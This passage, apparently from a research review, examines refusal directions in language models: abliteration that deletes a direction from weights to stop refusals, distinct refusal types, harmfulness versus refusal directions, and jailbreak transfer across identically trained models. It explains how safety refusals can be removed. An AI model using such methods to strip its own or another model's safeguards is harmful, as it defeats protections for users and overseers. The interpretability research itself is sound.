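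The optimised directions also show that the difference-of-means direction contains more than refusal. Deleting the difference-of-means direction lowered Qwen2.5-14B's TruthfulQA score from 70.8 to 63.3, while deleting the optimised direction lowered it only to 67.9. Across the models, deleting either kind of direction stopped refusals about equally well. Much of the TruthfulQA loss from ordinary abliteration is therefore probably avoidable.

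### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models decline requests for reasons other than harm. They may lack the information or ability to answer, or a question may assume that they have a body. Joad and colleagues collected 11 sets of requests covering these cases and several kinds of harm, and estimated a direction for each set in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and an early Qwen model.

The directions differed. In Gemma, most pairs had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and some were almost at right angles. Directions for safety and content policy were more similar to one another than to those for missing information or missing abilities.

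The directions nevertheless had much the same effect when added to the models' activations. Joad and colleagues used 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, chosen so that the unaltered models refused half of each. Most of the directions made the models refuse nearly every request. The refusals differed mainly in their wording. For example, one direction made the model stress that it wasn't human, and another made it say that it didn't understand.

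Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions act as one control for whether the model refuses. This is plausible, but almost every refusal rate is close to 100%, which makes differences between directions hard to see. The direction for incomplete requests also fits this conclusion poorly. In Qwen, it gave refusal rates of 50% on harmful requests and 47% on harmless ones, close to the model's original rates.

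Joad and colleagues say that deleting the general safety direction suppressed refusals related to safety or content policy, but the models still refused roughly 30–50% of the requests in the sets that had nothing to do with safety. On a pool of requests from all the sets, the deletion stopped only 1.8% of Gemma's refusals, 12.5% of Qwen's and 14.1% of Llama's. These figures are surprisingly low given the reported suppression, because six of the 11 sets concern safety or content policy.

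They also estimated one direction from a mixture of all 11 sets. Removing it stopped 69.5% of Llama's refusals, 81.1% of Gemma's and 87.1% of Qwen's. This is strong evidence that the different kinds of refusal share something a single direction can capture.

That result is compatible with 11 directions that differ from one another. Suppose each one is an equal mixture of a shared direction c and a part of its own, sᵢ, at right angles to c and to all the other sᵢ:

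vᵢ = √½ c + √½ sᵢ.

Any two of the 11 directions vᵢ then have a cosine similarity of 0.5, which is typical of what Joad and colleagues measured. Deleting a single vᵢ removes half of an activation that lies along c. Deleting the average of all 11 removes 11/12 of that activation, because the parts that differ mostly cancel out in the average. A model can therefore have both 11 distinct refusal directions and one dominant direction.

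Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation down into a small number of features, and found a similar arrangement in Gemma and Llama. The kinds of refusal shared a core of features, and each kind also had some features of its own.

Other research also supports a dominant direction. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) describes a common direction behind refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals for safety in versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), deleting one direction from the weights reduced refusal from 100% to zero in a Qwen model and from 57.5% to zero in an OLMo model. In a Llama model, refusal fell only from 90% to 47.5%. That may reflect a poor choice of direction, since Arditi and colleagues had more success with the Llama family.

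For many models, then, an editor mostly needs to remove one direction. But removing the mixed direction left between 13% and 31% of refusals in place, so refusal must also depend on something else.

### Recognising harm and refusing

A model could lose its tendency to refuse a request and still represent it internally as harmful. Zhao and colleagues looked for this separation at the end of the user's request and at the end of the formatting that the chat template adds after it. Researchers usually estimate the refusal direction at the second point.

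Zhao and colleagues compared models' activations at the end of the request and at the end of the formatting, a few tokens later. When the models had wrongly answered a harmful request, the activations at the end of the request resembled those for refused harmful requests, but at the end of the formatting they resembled those for answered harmless requests. The activations therefore mainly tracked harmfulness at the first point and refusal at the second. Zhao and colleagues computed a difference of means at each point to get a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1.

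They then tested whether the two directions have different effects. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, and told it to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. A model that treats a request as harmful should therefore give the agreeable reply, whereas it would usually refuse.

| Kind of request | Change to the activations | Usual reply afterwards |
|---|---|---|
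| Harmless | None | No |
| Harmless | Add the harmfulness direction | Certainly |
| Harmless | Add the refusal direction | No |
| Harmful | None | Certainly |
| Harmful | Subtract the harmfulness direction | No |
| Harmful | Subtract the refusal direction | Certainly |

The harmfulness direction changed the models' judgement and the refusal direction generally did not, which is good evidence that the two do different things. It is weaker evidence that the refusal direction carries no information about harm, because subtracting the refusal direction also makes agreeable words such as "Certainly" more likely, and this could have hidden a shift in judgement towards "No".

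In an experiment that didn't involve abliteration, Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models to comply with harmful requests. The models complied, but their internal measures of harmfulness and refusal hardly changed, so the fine-tuning seems to have altered something later in the process.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* comes closer to testing an abliterated model. The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read a property from a model's activations, to detect moral content. In all three models, the probes were 100% accurate before and after the researchers deleted the refusal direction. Moral content is broader than harm, and an accurate probe shows that the information is present, not that the model uses it. Still, the Qwen and OLMo models retained this information even though they had stopped refusing altogether.

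A model's representation of harm seems to contribute to refusal. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) tested 200 jailbreak prompts, which wrap a harmful request in text meant to get past a model's refusal training. Deleting a harm direction reduced refusal of these prompts from about 94% to about 60%. A different mechanism may have produced the remaining refusals, or the deletion may have missed part of the representation of harm.

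### Twelve models trained alike

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, removed most of the differences that complicate comparisons between released models. They took base models with about one billion parameters that another project had trained on the same data with different seeds, which determined the random starting weights and the order of the training text. They then gave every model the same safety training, again varying only the seed.

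Chang and colleagues studied refusal directions in 12 models, using three base models with four safety-training seeds each. They estimated a direction separately in each model and deleted it from the weights. The rate of non-refusals in response to plain harmful requests rose from 26.4% before the edit to 94.1% after it. It rose by a factor of 2.8 to 4.3, depending on the model, exceeding the doubling they had set as their criterion. Deleting a random direction from three of the models changed the rate by at most 2.5 percentage points.

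The 12 models' responses to jailbreak prompts suggest that they differ in how they refuse, although they appear to refuse in the same way when judged by this edit. Chang and colleagues compared 150 models, trained on 25 datasets, on 3,212 jailbreak prompts. For each pair of models, they calculated how similar the two were in which prompts got past their refusals, and corrected for chance variation in the responses.

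| What two models have in common | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The same base model | 0.984 |
| The same training data, but separately trained base models | 0.811 |
| Neither base model nor training data | 0.779 |

Changing the base model affected which jailbreak worked best far more than changing the training data did. The jailbreak that worked best on one model was also the best on the other in 67% of pairs that shared a base model, compared with 27% of pairs that had only their training data in common.

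The judge, WildGuard, made many errors on these prompts. In a sample that people also labeled, it counted 54.9% of responses as non-refusals, while the people counted 29.7%. But human labels for four of the models also showed closer agreement between models with the same base, so the judge's errors don't explain the pattern.

Chang and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to the refusal direction. For each jailbreak prompt, they measured how far one model's activation extended along its refusal direction, relative to that model's usual range. They then set a separately trained model's activation to the matching value along that second model's own refusal direction. In the first three pairings, this raised the correlation between the two models from 0.80–0.84 to 0.89–0.90. Over all 12 pairings, it closed 49% of the gap between the original correlation and the correlation between models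 with the same base. Assigning the values to the wrong prompts made the models disagree more.

A single number for each prompt therefore accounts for about half of the disagreement. The models seem to use that number in a similar way but compute different values for the same prompt, much as models A and B could have different detectors that act on one direction. The other half must come from something this number doesn't capture.

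The controlled comparison shows two things that hobbyists' releases could not have shown. Even if every released model were as easy to edit as these 12, the models could still differ in which requests they refuse. Chance in training can also make a model look resistant to editing. When Chang and colleagues estimated the direction under one common setting, deleting it raised non-refusal to 90–95% in the eight models built on two of the base models, but only to 43–51% in the four built on the third. When they chose a direction separately for each model, non-refusal reached at least 79.9% in all 12.

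A researcher who had tested only the common setting might have looked for the cause in the third model's data or safety training, which were the same as the others'. Developers usually release only one training run of each model, so when their models differ, we can't tell whether the cause is the developer's choices or random variation between runs. Chang and colleagues studied only small models, though, and larger ones may vary less from run to run.

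### Carrying a direction from one model to another

Directions from two separately trained models can't be compared directly, because the entries of their activation vectors have no common meaning. Two models could work identically except that one's activations are rotated by 90 degrees, so that one represents refusal as (1, 0) and the other as (0, 1). Among Chang and colleagues' 12 models, refusal directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.947 when the models shared a base. The average for separately trained models was −0.021, which corresponds to nearly a right angle. Removing a direction taken unchanged from a separately trained model had almost no effect on refusal.

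They therefore fitted a rotation between each pair of models by comparing their activations on the same instructions. A rotation can turn a direction but can't create one, so if the rotated direction removes refusal, the information must have come from the other model. They measured the result as

T = (rise in non-refusal with the other model's direction) / (rise with the model's own direction).

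A T of 1 means that the carried-over direction worked as well as the model's own. T averaged 0.903, compared with 0.043 for a rotation fitted on mismatched instructions. In 11 of the 12 models, T met the criterion set in advance by being at least 0.5 and at least 0.3 above the mismatched control. In the other model, T was 0.427, which corresponds to a rise from 29.5% to about 58%, compared with 95.3% for the model's own direction.

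This is good evidence that something useful carries over, but the rotated direction may not have been the receiving model's own refusal direction. In three models, it worked about as well as the model's own direction even though its cosine similarity with the closest direction found in that model was only about 0.5. In three others, the similarity was above 0.9, but T was only 0.59 to 0.79. Chang and colleagues conclude that a rotation can carry the direction over, but that the resulting direction is "not shown to be the target's own". The fit also relied heavily on the chat template's formatting, which is the same in every prompt.

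Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, had earlier used rotations to transfer refusal directions between models of different architectures. Most chat models are transformers, which use attention to combine information from different tokens. Deleting a transferred direction made harmful requests succeed more often in every non-transformer model they tested, while deleting a random direction transferred the same way had much less effect. Evidently, models with different architectures can represent refusal similarly enough for a direction from one to work in another.

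Directions computed the same way in two models may not represent the same thing. Chang and colleagues computed a harm direction at the end of the request, as Zhao and colleagues had done, in models from 75 training runs. In 71 of them, the request's last token explained 97–99% of the variation along this direction. This is probably because 84% of the harmful requests used for the estimate ended in a word, compared with 19% of the harmless ones, so the "harm" direction largely reflected how a request ended. In the other four runs, the last token explained only 3–5% of the variation, and nobody knows what the direction represented. Zhao and colleagues' direction probably captured more than how a request ended, because it changed the models' answers about harm.

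### Is refusal universal in form or in mechanism?

**Universality of form** is better supported in a loose version than in a strict one. In several Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, refusal depends on a small number of directions, and one well-chosen direction accounts for most of it. The successful rotations also support a shared form, because they preserve lengths and angles and would work poorly between models whose activations had very different geometry. The strict version, that every model has one direction whose deletion removes nearly all refusal, fails because deleting a single direction only halved refusal in one Llama model, and Wollschläger and colleagues found further directions with effects of their own. Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, and Wollschläger and colleagues' results suggest that larger models may spread refusal over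 more dimensions.

**Universality of mechanism** has much less support. Zhao and colleagues found that all three of their models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, which suggests a common outline of detecting harm and then refusing. The computation within that outline can differ. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* examined attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. The heads most closely aligned with the common refusal direction were in the last fifth of the layers in Llama and Qwen, but in Gemma they were spread from about 12% to 60% of the way through. The researchers caution that these heads don't fully explain how the direction arises.

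*Universal Refusal Circuits Across LLMs* (2026) makes the strongest case for universality. It argues that refusal in different models combines shared concepts. Its evidence is that an edit derived from one model also works on another. As with the rotations, this doesn't show that the models refuse by the same computation.

The disagreements among Chang and colleagues' models also don't settle whether models share one refusal mechanism, because two models could perform the same computation but give different weight to the same features of a prompt. But if models trained separately on the same data can disagree this much about which jailbreaks to refuse, the success of one edit on models from different companies is weak evidence that they all compute refusal in the same way.
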